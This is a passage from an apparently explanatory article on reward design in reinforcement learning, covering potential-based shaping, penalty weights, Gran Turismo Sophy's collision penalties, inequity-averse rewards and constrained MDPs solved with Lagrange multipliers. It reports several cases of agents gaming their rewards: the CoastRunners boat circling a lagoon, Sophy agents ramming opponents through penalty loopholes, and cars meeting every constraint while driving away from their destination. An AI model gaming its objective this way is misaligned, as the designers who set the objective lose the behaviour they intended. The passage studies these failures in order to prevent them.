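In SimpleCrossing with the 7×7 view, unshaped agents averaged 0.89, and neither potential improved on that. With the 5×5 view, all ten unshaped runs succeeded, but three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned and went in loops until time ran out.

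Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the failures came from the small reward for standing still, which was 0.2 per step in the corridor example. This reward cancels out in the discounted return, but PPO learns from batches of individual steps, and their software also rescaled the rewards. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out had collected more total undiscounted reward than those that reached the goal. To test this explanation, they added a constant to the potential so that standing still brought a small penalty instead. Two of ten runs still failed, so the reward for standing still cannot be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown.

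Evidence from larger problems is more limited. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run, a much harder task than crossing a small grid, though not a game. Potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary shaping rewards, but its results depended much less on how large the designer made each term, which saves a good deal of tuning. The researchers also found that the discount factor inside the shaping term made training unstable, so they left it out and gave up the strict guarantee.

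### Scale and shift

In theory, adding a constant to the potential does not change which policy is best, but Müller and Kudenko showed that it can determine whether an agent learns in a reasonable time.

The first time an agent tries an action, its estimate of that action's value rises if the reward is higher than the initial Q-value implies, and the agent tends to repeat the action. If the reward is lower, the estimate falls and the agent tries something else. When every Q-value starts at $Q_0$, the threshold is a reward of $(1-\gamma)Q_0$. Good shaping should put the rewards for moves to a higher potential above this threshold and the rewards for all other moves below it.

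The first test used the ideal potential, the best achievable return, on a 25×25 grid. Agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 still did not learn the route within 100,000 steps, while those that started at zero, or 0.01 away from it, learned quickly. When the starting value is too high, every action turns out worse than the agent estimated, so it has to try them all, and when the starting value is too low, even a bad action turns out better than estimated, so the agent keeps repeating it.

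Multiplying the potential by a larger number does not solve this. The reward for stepping into the goal is the goal reward minus the potential of the cell before it. If the goal reward is 3 and that cell has a potential of 5, the agent receives −2 the first time it reaches the goal. If the potential is negative, every way of ending the episode looks attractive, as the lava did. So when Q-values start at zero and there is no reward along the way, the potential has to stay between zero and the goal reward.

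Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state works better. Müller and Kudenko add $b/(\gamma - 1)$, which raises the shaping reward by $b$ on every step except the last. Setting $b = (1-\gamma)Q_0 - r$, where $Q_0$ is the initial Q-value and $r$ is the game's usual reward per step, cancels the effect of both.

On a grid where only reaching the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best policy within 250,000 steps only when $b$ matched their initial Q-values. The method also worked with DQN on two classic control games. In Mountain Car, the player must rock an underpowered car out of a valley and loses 1 point per step. The potential rewarded speed, and agents learned the best policies with $b = 1$, which offsets the point lost at each step. In Cart Pole, the player balances a pole on a cart and gains 1 point per step. Agents trained with any $b$ of zero or below did better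 than those trained without shaping, but positive values ruined performance.

The shift has a drawback because it cannot apply to the final step. On a grid where the agent lost 1 point per move, the correct $b$ made every ending, including a timeout, look very attractive, and some runs never recovered. The shift seems best suited to games with long episodes and few ways to end one.

A smoothly varying potential can also penalize small improvements when its values are positive, because the shaping reward discounts the next state's potential. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a current potential of 50, a move has to raise the potential by more than about 0.5 to earn a positive shaping reward. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, so that each step closer to the goal raises it by a larger amount.

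### Advice and potentials that change

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to put a number on every state, but their advice can be lost when it is converted into potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues give the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second, the difference in potential is zero (ignoring discounting), so the agent gets no extra reward for taking the action in the first state.

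They proposed that the agent learn a suitable potential during training, from whatever bonus the expert wants to give. This relies on an earlier result by Devlin and Kudenko, who showed in 2012 that a potential may change while the agent learns. The shaping reward becomes

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \Phi_t(s_t)$$

Each state's potential is measured when the agent visits it, so the terms still cancel and the total is $-\Phi_0(s_0)$. On the 20×20 grid, the bonus for moving right or down had trapped the agent in a loop, but after this conversion it sped up learning significantly.

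But Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found a flaw in Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so the shaping rewards from step $t$ onwards sum to $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which can differ between actions available in the same state. Harutyunyan and colleagues had corrected only for the initial potential, which they set to zero. Bad advice could therefore leave the agent with a permanently worse policy, and the original experiments had used only good advice. When Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, it kept the best policy but no longer sped up learning. Their alternative leaves the reward unchanged. It biases the agent's choice of action towards the advice at first, then gradually reduces that bias to zero.

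Potentials that change during training also need care with algorithms such as DQN, which store past moves and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma points out that updating the arrival state's potential in a stored move, but not the departure state's, breaks the cancellation. Updating both is consistent, but the agent then learns from a reward that keeps changing.

Recent papers choose the potential in different ways. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's own current estimate of future return. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report that this helped in some environments and made learning worse in others. *APF+* (2025), which is aimed at games with complex visual input, has the agent learn a potential from the data it gathers in training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to keep improving the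 potential throughout training.

Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, help in games with very sparse rewards, but they are not naturally potential-based and can also change the best policy. Bahrpeyma reviews several corrections by Forbes and colleagues. One subtracts every bonus by the end of the episode. A later one, ADOPS, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust the bonus whenever it would make a worse action look better. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with sparse rewards, ADOPS kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while earlier potential-based corrections did not. Its guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

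### A wrong goal stays wrong

Potential-based shaping preserves the goal the reward expresses, even if that goal is mistaken. For example, OpenAI could have shaped the CoastRunners boat's reward with a potential that rises along the course. If circling in the lagoon outscored any normal race before shaping, it would still have done so afterwards, because shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

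In the boat race, laps and shuffling back and forth earn the same reward. A potential that rises clockwise around the track doesn't break the tie, because it has to drop again where the lap begins, and that drop cancels the shaping reward from the rest of the lap. Adding a lap counter to the state lets the potential keep rising, but the total shaping reward over an episode still depends only on the starting state, so the two behaviours remain tied.

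Shaping could hide a faulty reward for a while. A boat that follows the potential may head for the finish line early in training and discover the lagoon only later, so it is worth checking a shaped agent's behaviour late in training as well as early. To make racing the best policy, the designer has to add a bonus or penalty that does not cancel out.

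## Penalties and bonuses that change what the agent wants

Designers usually add such terms as a weighted sum. They list the unwanted events, give each one a penalty weight $w_k$, and subtract that weight whenever the event happens:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - \sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}_k(s,a)$$

Here $R$ is the main reward, and $\mathbf{1}_k(s,a)$ equals 1 if event $k$ happens on that step and 0 otherwise. A bonus is the same term with the opposite sign. The best policy depends on the size of every weight because these terms do not cancel as they do in potential-based shaping.

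### Too low and too high

Suppose a racing agent could learn one of three policies. The aggressive one earns 10 points of main reward per race and causes four collisions, the careful one earns 7 and causes one, and the third parks at the start and earns nothing. (The figures are invented.) The best policy then depends on the penalty weight per collision:

| Total reward per race | Weight 0.5 | Weight 3 | Weight 10 |
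|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (10 points, 4 collisions) | 8 | −2 | −30 |
| Careful (7 points, 1 collision) | 6.5 | 4 | −3 |
| Parked (0 points, 0 collisions) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Aggressive driving is best for any weight below 1, and parking for any weight above 7. A designer who raises the weight from 0.2 to 0.8 would see no improvement in a fully trained agent and might wrongly conclude that the penalty does not work. To find the useful range in advance, the designer would need to know the scores and collision counts of policies that no agent has learned yet.

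Sometimes no penalty weight makes the designer's preferred policy score highest. If the careful policy earned 4 points and caused two collisions, it would beat the aggressive policy only for weights above 3 and beat parking only for weights below 2. No weight meets both conditions, so the careful policy would never be the best of the three, even if it were exactly the compromise the designer wanted.

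The weights also have to allow for how often each event happens. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, Brodeur describes training cars to follow a path at a target speed during an internship at Ubisoft. A car starts on the path but not at the right speed, so with equal weights the agent is likely to focus on one requirement and neglect the other. An experienced developer would give the more frequent behaviour a smaller weight, but in harder tasks somebody has to watch the trained agent before adjusting the weights. These cars could need more than a dozen hours of training before they drove well, so a few rounds of adjustment could take days or weeks. Brodeur saw one reward function at the company that was almost 400 lines long.

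### The Arena grid search

Ubisoft researchers, working with the Montreal research institute Mila, measured how quickly this problem grows. In their test game, Arena, an agent must reach a green tile. It can move, turn, jump and recharge its energy, and it earns 1 point for reaching the tile, plus a small shaping reward for getting closer. The researchers added up to three requirements: look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time.

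Each requirement had its own penalty weight, and the researchers tried seven values for each, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. They trained one agent per combination for 3 million steps and tested it on 1,000 episodes. A useful policy had to be feasible, meaning it met every requirement, and do well at reaching the tile.

| Requirements | Training runs | Feasible policies that also did the task well |
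|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many, with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Looking at the marker hardly interferes with walking to the tile, so agents met that requirement at all seven weights, and only the larger weights hurt the main task. The lava requirement interferes much more. Of the 49 agents trained with both requirements, only two met both and navigated well. One used weights of 0.10 and 2.0, a 20-fold difference, and the other used 0.25 and 1.0, a 4-fold difference, so a designer who gave both requirements the same weight would have missed them.

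With three requirements, the search took more than a billion training steps and found nothing usable. Testing every combination of seven values for each of five requirements would take 16,807 runs.

The search probably makes hand-tuning look somewhat worse than it is. Each combination had only one run, and reinforcement learning results vary from run to run. The researchers also acknowledge that a grid wastes effort on combinations an experienced designer would skip. But the requirements could be met. The same team later used a method that adjusts the weights automatically during training, and the resulting Arena agents met these three requirements and two more while still reaching the tile. Those agents trained for 10 million steps, so some of the 343 failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

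Good weights cannot make up for a missing requirement. In Brodeur's project, where the software also set the weights automatically, the cars turned around at the start and drove away from their destination at the target speed. The path requirement measured only their sideways distance from the path, so they still met every requirement. Brodeur fixed this by adding a requirement to make progress along the path.

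### Ending an episode early or late

Penalties and bonuses can also change how long an agent tries to make an episode last. Ubisoft's researchers warn that a bonus may lead an agent to delay the ending to collect more of it, while a penalty may lead it to end the episode as soon as possible.

For example, suppose the goal is 30 steps away and worth 10 points, an episode can last 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted. A designer who wants the agent to look at a marker could give it 0.5 points for every step it spends looking. The agent would earn 10 + 15 = 25 points by walking straight to the goal while watching the marker, but 10 + 50 = 60 points by watching the marker for the whole episode and reaching the goal on the last step.

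The designer could instead subtract 0.5 points for every step on which the agent looks away from the marker. An agent that has learned to watch the marker loses nothing and goes straight to the goal. But an agent that has not learned this would lose 15 points on the way to a 10-point goal, for a total of −5. If there is a pit next to the start, the agent can jump into it and lose only 0.5 points. An agent that discovers the pit early in training may never learn to watch the marker.

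Even a constant cost has this effect. A cost of $c$ per step over an episode of $T$ steps adds up to

$$-c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

so shorter episodes lose less. In a game that never ends, the total is $-c/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, and the cost changes nothing. Designers often charge for time on purpose, since it encourages an agent to hurry, but they need to check that finishing the task is the most attractive way to stop paying. Reversing a requirement is also less simple than it looks, because turning a penalty for looking away into a bonus for looking at the marker reverses the incentive to end the episode.

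### How much task success a penalty can cost

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, analysed the trade between a designer's preferences and the original task. Their reward is

$$r_\beta(s,a) = r(s,a) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

where $p$ gives the probabilities of the outcomes associated with an action and $q$ gives the probabilities the designer would prefer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $p$ is from $q$, and is zero when they match. The coefficient $\beta$ is a penalty weight.

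Their main result applies to any penalty that is never negative and has a maximum size per step, so it covers the collision example too. Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy for the original reward and $\pi_\beta$ the best policy once the penalty is included. Write $J$ for a policy's expected original return and $C$ for its expected total penalty before weighting. Since $\pi_\beta$ is best for the combined reward,

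$$J(\pi_\beta) - \beta C(\pi_\beta) \ge J(\pi_0) - \beta C(\pi_0)$$

Rearranging this gives a limit on how much original return the penalty can cost:

$$J(\pi_0) - J(\pi_\beta) \le \beta\,\big(C(\pi_0) - C(\pi_\beta)\big) \le \frac{\beta\, C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $C_{\max}$ is the largest possible penalty on one step. In the racing example, a weight of 3 costs the agent 3 points of main reward, well within the limit of 3 × (4 − 1) = 9. If every state has a single best action, and the right-hand limit is smaller than the narrowest gap in Q-value between a best action and its nearest rival, the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

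These limits are often too loose to help in choosing a weight. With $\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the largest penalty in the version that Wu and colleagues describe, about 6.9, the possible loss is also about 6.9. The limit therefore guarantees nothing in a game with a single goal worth 1 point, because the possible loss is larger than the whole reward.

Task return can also drop suddenly as the penalty weight $\beta$ increases. In a one-step example from the paper, one action earns 1 point but has a penalty of about 1.39 before weighting, and the other earns nothing and has no penalty. The agent should take the first action when $\beta$ is below about 0.72 and the second when it is above, so its task return falls from 1 to 0 at that threshold.

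Wu and colleagues also report an experiment on DoorKey, a MiniGrid game in which an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After 2 million training steps, agents with $\beta = 0.01$ succeeded 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for agents without the penalty. Each figure is an average of three runs, with no measure of the variation between them. Episodes averaged 29 steps with the penalty and 75 without it, but the records do not show whether failed episodes are included.

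It is unclear what caused the improvement. In the public version of the code, the "outcome" is a formula based on straight-line distance to the goal. The penalty is about 2.8 at the goal and approaches 6.9 far away, so the agent receives a penalty on every step. It might have done better because of the distance information, the penalty for taking more steps, or the particular shape of the formula.

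A comparison with matched controls could separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues fixed a plan for one on 18 September 2026 but have not reported any results. The plan includes six groups: no added reward, a constant cost per step, a plain distance penalty, potential-based shaping, the full IncentRL penalty, and the IncentRL penalty with its constant part removed. The main comparison is between the full penalty and plain distance, with ten new training runs for each. So far, the evidence suggests that a small penalty can coexist with better task performance, but not that IncentRL's formula is better than a simpler one.

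Wu and colleagues also searched for $\beta$ automatically, by training agents with a batch of values and choosing new values near the successful ones. Over four rounds, the average value fell from 0.106 to 0.017. With the public code's default settings, such a search would take about 306 million training steps, 153 times as many as a single run. Nobody has yet compared this method with random search using the same number of training steps.

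### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the original Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony AI built to race against people in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. Its reward is one of the most successful weighted rewards. Human stewards judge collisions in serious races by ambiguous rules. Some contact is acceptable, and blame depends on context. The agent could detect from the game when two cars touched, but not who was at fault.

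The designers tuned the weights by hand, separately for each of three tracks. The main reward was the distance gained along the centre line since the last observation, and the agent received none of it while off the course. The other terms were as follows:

| Term | How the designers calculated it |
|---|---|
| Leaving the track | Time off course × speed squared |
| Hitting a wall | Time in contact × speed squared |
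| Tyre slip | Larger when the tyres slide further from the direction they point |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, negative for metres lost |
| Any collision | A fixed penalty, whoever was at fault |
| Rear-ending | Square of the difference in velocity between the cars |
| Unsporting collision | A further fixed penalty for collisions the agent probably caused |

Rewarding progress alone did not make the agent try to win. When it was behind a fast opponent, it learned to follow and collect its progress reward without risking a crash, so the designers added the passing term. This term penalizes losing ground as much as it rewards gaining it, so the agent cannot collect extra reward by repeatedly falling back and catching up, as the bicycle agent did by moving away from its goal and back.

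The track penalty discouraged corner-cutting, and squaring the speed penalised fast shortcuts especially heavily. Removing the penalty on the Maggiore track reduced the share of laps within the course limits from 98 to 90 per cent and raised the average lap time from 114.47 to 115.07 seconds, so in this case the penalty helped the main task. On the much faster Sarthe track, the designers used speed without squaring it, to stop the values from becoming enormous. They also doubled the penalty at two difficult sets of bends and left out the tyre-slip term.

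Sony AI revised its collision penalty several times. *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) recounts that the first agents were penalized for every collision and became too cautious, braking near other cars and giving way when opponents approached. To show this effect, the team trained an agent with a very large penalty. Much like the parked car in the example above, it pulled over. It waited for everyone to pass and then drove around the track alone.

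The team then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. It had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so it wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Under every version of the penalty, the agents found ways to hit opponents without being penalised. Just over a week before the first public race, in July 2021, the agents were pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively, and test drivers warned that stewards would disqualify the agents.

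The final reward combined both ideas. It included a small penalty for any collision, which left no loopholes. Larger penalties for rear-ending and, on Sarthe, for other unsporting contact discouraged the worst behaviour without making the agent too cautious in traffic. When Wurman and colleagues later tested agents with parts of the collision penalty removed, the agents were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards considered them much too unsportsmanlike.

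In July, a team of four top human drivers beat four copies of Sophy by 86 points to 70. The agents received two collision penalties and one warning, and the humans received one penalty. After further changes to the training, network, rewards and opponents, Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. It still received two penalties for excessive contact on Sarthe, where the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

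The reward was only partly responsible for the improvement. Sony AI thinks that the penalty for any collision no longer made the agents timid because they had become better at driving close to other cars and had trained against better opponents. To test the effect of opponents, the team trained five agents against each of three groups of drivers. Agents trained against only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents trained against reckless opponents learned to stay away from other cars and were not very competitive. Training against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results for both collisions and competitiveness. A weight that works with one set of opponents may therefore fail with another.

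People also chose which agents raced. Policies saved at different points in training differed slightly in skill and driving etiquette, so a committee compared their results and watched videos before sending the best candidates to test drivers. For the October race on Sarthe, the designers used one policy for the crowded first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

### Rewards that depend on other players

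In some games, the designer cares about how an agent's behaviour affects the whole group. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues studied two such games in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018). Each game has five players, who earn 1 point per apple.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a separate field. The river starts too dirty for any apples to grow. Somebody has to clean it, but whoever does is away from the field while the others eat. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Picking quickly is best for each player in the short run, but the group does best if everyone holds back. In both games, a player can also fine another, which takes 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target.

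Agents trained only on their own apples did badly at both games. Hughes and colleagues changed the reward using a model from economics by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. For player $i$ among $N$ players with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

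The $\alpha$ term is a penalty for being behind other players, which the researchers compare to envy. The $\beta$ term is a penalty for being ahead, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. With these values, if one player has 10 points and the other four have 2 each, the guilt penalty takes 0.4 points from the leader and the envy penalty takes 10 from each of the others.

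Agents rarely ate at the same moment, so comparing their rewards on a single step would mean little. Instead, the comparison used a running total for each agent, in which older rewards gradually faded, and every agent could see everyone's total.

The two terms worked in different games. In Cleanup, when all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many more apples. Cleaning quickly reduces the guilt penalty because it gives the other players more to eat. The envy term did not help there. In Harvest, the guilt term helped only a little, but the envy term helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined players who picked too much, and the others learned to pick less. In both games, the benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the extra term, which suggests that the term works by making distant consequences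 affect the agent's reward immediately.

Agents with the guilt term are easy to exploit. A selfish player in Cleanup can stay in the field and eat while the others clean, and it incurs no guilt penalty for being ahead. The cleaners aren't penalized either, since they are behind, so their reward gives them no reason to fine the selfish player. Hughes and colleagues found that the guilt term produced cooperation in Cleanup only when most or all of the group had it. A designer could use the guilt term for a team of computer-controlled characters, but it would be risky in a game where selfish opponents can join.

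The envy term offers some protection because it gives an agent a reason to punish. But each fine destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and fines wiped out much of what the Harvest groups gained by picking apples more sustainably.

A simpler prosocial scheme would give every agent the group's total reward. Hughes and colleagues argue against it because an agent can become lazy when its teammates earn its reward, and because it gets credit for events it had no part in, a problem that grows with group size. They did not include such agents in their comparison, so their results do not show which approach works better. A group reward would not protect against selfish players either, because an agent would gain as much from an apple that a free-rider eats as from one it eats itself, and so would have no reason to stop cleaning when others free-ride.

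## Constraints: setting limits instead of weights

A designer using a weighted sum chooses the penalty for each collision and finds out after training how many collisions the agent still has. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable number of collisions instead, and the training algorithm sets the penalty.

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds one or more cost functions $C_k(s,a)$ to an ordinary MDP, each with a limit $d_k$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy and $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, discounted in the same way. The problem is then

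$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

The designer wants the policy with the highest return that stays within the limits. In the earlier racing example, the aggressive policy earned 10 points with four collisions per race, the careful one earned 7 points with one collision, and the parked car earned no points and had no collisions. If the limit is one collision per race, the careful policy is best. The designer does not need to know that a collision penalty would need a weight between 1 and 7 to produce the same choice.

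### How training finds the weights

The usual way to solve a CMDP is to combine the return and the limits into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. The algorithm looks for the policy that makes $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible and the multipliers that make it as small as possible. While the policy breaks limit $k$, the bracket is positive, so a larger $\lambda_k$ makes $\mathcal{L}$ smaller. While the policy keeps within the limit, a smaller $\lambda_k$ does. In practice, training repeats three steps:

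1. Improve the policy with any ordinary algorithm, such as PPO or SAC, on the reward $R - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k$.
2. Let the policy play, and measure its average cost $\hat{J}_{C_k}$ for each constraint.
3. Update each multiplier with a step size $\eta$: $\ \lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(\hat{J}_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$

Suppose an agent stands in lava on 6 per cent of its steps, the limit is 1 per cent and the multiplier's step size is 10. The multiplier then rises by 10 × (0.06 − 0.01) = 0.5, so the penalty for each step in lava grows by half a point in the next round. If the agent cuts its time in lava to 0.5 per cent, the next update lowers the multiplier by 0.05. The update takes the maximum of the new value and zero, because a negative multiplier would reward the agent for standing in lava.

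In the racing example, suppose the limit is one collision per race, the step size is 0.2, the multiplier starts at zero, and the agent finds the best policy before each update. The agent first drives aggressively and exceeds the limit by three collisions, so the multiplier rises to 0.6. Aggressive driving is still best at that weight, so the multiplier rises again, to 1.2. Careful driving is now best, and it causes exactly one collision per race, which meets the limit, so the multiplier stays at 1.2.

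With a step size of 3, the first update would take the multiplier to 9, and the agent would park. The next update would lower it to 6, where careful driving is best. In theory the agent parks only temporarily, but a real agent that has learned to park may take a long time to start driving again.

### When the best policy is random

In the second version of the racing example, the careful policy earned 4 points with two collisions, and no penalty weight could make it the best of the three policies. Limiting collisions to an average of two doesn't make it the best either, because an agent can toss a coin before each race, driving aggressively on heads and parking on tails. This agent averages 5 points and two collisions, so it meets the limit and scores higher than careful driving.

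An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. Ubisoft's researchers note that this is not true of CMDPs in general, so the search has to include policies that choose actions at random. When one deterministic policy exceeds a constraint's limit and the next stays below it, randomizing lets the agent meet the limit exactly.

The designer presumably did not want a car that drives recklessly in half its races, and adding another limit helps. If the agent may park in at most 5 per cent of races, its best mixture is to drive carefully in 90 per cent, drive aggressively in 5 per cent and park in the other 5 per cent, for an average of 4.1 points.

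Without that extra limit, training is also unstable. Aggressive driving is best when the multiplier is below 2.5 and parking is best when it is above, so the multiplier oscillates around 2.5 and the agent switches between the two behaviors. Collisions may average two per race over training, but the policy saved at the end either crashes four times per race or stays parked. Neural networks change gradually, which probably softens these swings, but the designer should still test the saved policy against the limits instead of relying on the training average.

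### What a limit guarantees

The update rule itself gives a guarantee about that average. Each update raises the multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the excess cost, since taking the maximum with zero can only push it up. Adding up $N$ updates from a start at zero gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(\hat{J}_C^{(n)} - d\big) \ \le\ \frac{\lambda_{N+1}}{\eta N}$$

For example, if the lava multiplier is 5 after 1,000 updates with a step size of 10, the average excess is at most 5/10,000. The agent therefore spent at most 1.05 per cent of its measured steps in lava.

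The bound is useful only if the multiplier does not keep growing. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), which analyses several agents under shared constraints, makes the standard assumptions that costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier for that limit rises throughout training.

According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the Lagrangian method converges to the best feasible policy in the limit of infinite data. Real training runs use finite data, and the network may not be able to represent the best policy.

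Neither result protects the agent during training. A multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the agent breaks the limit. Because the limit applies to an average, an agent could also keep its lava rate at 1 per cent by avoiding lava in 99 episodes and spending all of the hundredth in it. If a rule must hold on every step, the designer needs a shield, a component that blocks or replaces forbidden actions.

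The limits also cover only the costs that somebody wrote down. Brodeur's self-driving cars met all their requirements while driving away from their destination.

A designer who fully understands a game's rules can get a firmer guarantee. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) builds a small game with a deliberate gap between the reward and the real goal. It keeps the multiplier fixed and derives an identity, specific to that game, showing that a hard cap on the cost bounds performance on the real goal. In most games, nobody knows the gap well enough to derive such an identity.

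### Limits as frequencies

Ubisoft's team had found no usable weights for three requirements when it ran a grid search in Arena, the navigation game with a marker, lava and an energy bar. It then trained SAC agents with Lagrange multipliers, making three changes to the standard method.

The first concerns the costs. In a standard CMDP, a cost can be any number, and it is hard to say whether a discounted total of, say, 3.7 is acceptable. Ubisoft's researchers cite an earlier team that had to train an unconstrained agent just to see what range of costs to expect. They instead allow only yes/no costs, which equal 1 on a step where the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The discounted total is then

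$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{behaviour } k), \qquad Z = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^T$$

Dividing by $Z$ turns the limit into a frequency, so a designer can allow lava on at most 1 per cent of steps. The software averages the cost over a batch of recent steps. A requirement to do something becomes a limit on not doing it, so "look at the marker 90 per cent of the time" becomes "look away at most 10 per cent of the time".

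| Limit | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Looking away from the marker | 10% of steps | 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | 40% of steps | 40% of steps |
| In lava | 1% of steps | 0.1% of steps |
| Below minimum energy | 1% of steps | 1% of steps |
| Above the speed limit | 1% of steps | not used |
| Reaching the goal | at least 99% of episodes | at least 80% of episodes |

Frequencies are easy to understand, but an agent can lower them by making a trip longer. If it spends two steps of a 40-step trip in lava, the frequency is 5 per cent. If it then waits until step 200, the frequency falls to 1 per cent and the agent meets the limit. A designer who cares about the number of burns per trip should count trips with burns, not steps.

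Measuring these frequencies also requires a program that can recognise the behaviour. When no simple rule can do this, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare frames from driving and other simulators with written descriptions. The result is the cost used to adjust the multiplier. The paper's subtitle summarises the outcome as "Safety Gains Without Anticipation".

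The second change keeps the multipliers from growing without bound. To show the problem, the researchers told an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this with a limit it could meet. By then the ordinary multiplier had grown so large that the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. The solution was to make all the weights add up to 1:

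$$\lambda_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{a_0} + \sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Training now adjusts the numbers $z_k$, and the main reward gets the remaining weight, $\lambda_0 = 1 - \sum_k \lambda_k$. With two constraints and $z_1 = z_2 = a_0 = 0$, the main reward and each constraint have a weight of one third. If the agent keeps breaking the first limit and $z_1$ rises to 3, that constraint's weight rises to 91 per cent, and it can never exceed 100 per cent. In the same test, the agent with normalised multipliers stayed stable.

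Normalisation also makes it harder for the agent to learn the main task, because almost no weight is left for the main reward while the agent is breaking several limits. In Arena, the agent handled each of the five behavioural limits well when it was imposed alone. With all five imposed together, the agent learned to obey every one but never did the task. Once it had found a safe way of doing nothing, it could hardly start travelling without breaking a limit.

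The third change therefore treats success as a constraint. The agent must reach the goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes, and the multiplier for this constraint rises while the agent falls short. The agent then met all five limits and also reached the goal. But success is rare at first, so the signal from this constraint is sparse. The best results came from also applying the success multiplier to the main reward whenever that multiplier was larger than $\lambda_0$. The main reward includes Arena's shaping term, so the agent received useful feedback long before its first success and learned much faster.

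These results are averages of five runs. The agents could also see how often they had shown each behaviour so far in the episode, so an agent that had reached its limit could act differently.

OpenWorld is a much larger game with hills, tunnels, multi-storey buildings and 50 jump-pads that throw the agent into the air. An agent trained there for up to 50 million steps learned to reach its goal and met four behavioural limits. This is good evidence that the method works beyond small test rooms, although the success requirement was only 80 per cent. The method still needs some tuning. The researchers used different step sizes for the multipliers in the two games, and found that updating the multipliers very often from old data made them overshoot.

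*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) trains robots with the main reward set to zero and the entire task stated as constraints, so there is no main objective to weigh against them. The designer has to get the limits right, because the agent has no incentive to do better than they require.

### Multipliers that lose their meaning

Roger Girgis, one of the Ubisoft researchers, later found with de Schaetzen and other colleagues that a multiplier may not have the effect its value suggests. Their paper, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), applied the same yes/no costs and normalised multipliers to GRPO, an algorithm popular for training language models. GRPO makes several attempts from the same starting point and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward from its own, then dividing by the group's standard deviation.

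If the designer first combines the reward and costs into one number, GRPO divides everything by the standard deviation of the mixture, $\sigma_S$. The weight that each cost really receives, relative to its own normal variation $\sigma_{C_k}$, is then

$$\tilde{\lambda}_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{\sigma_{C_k}}{\sigma_S}$$

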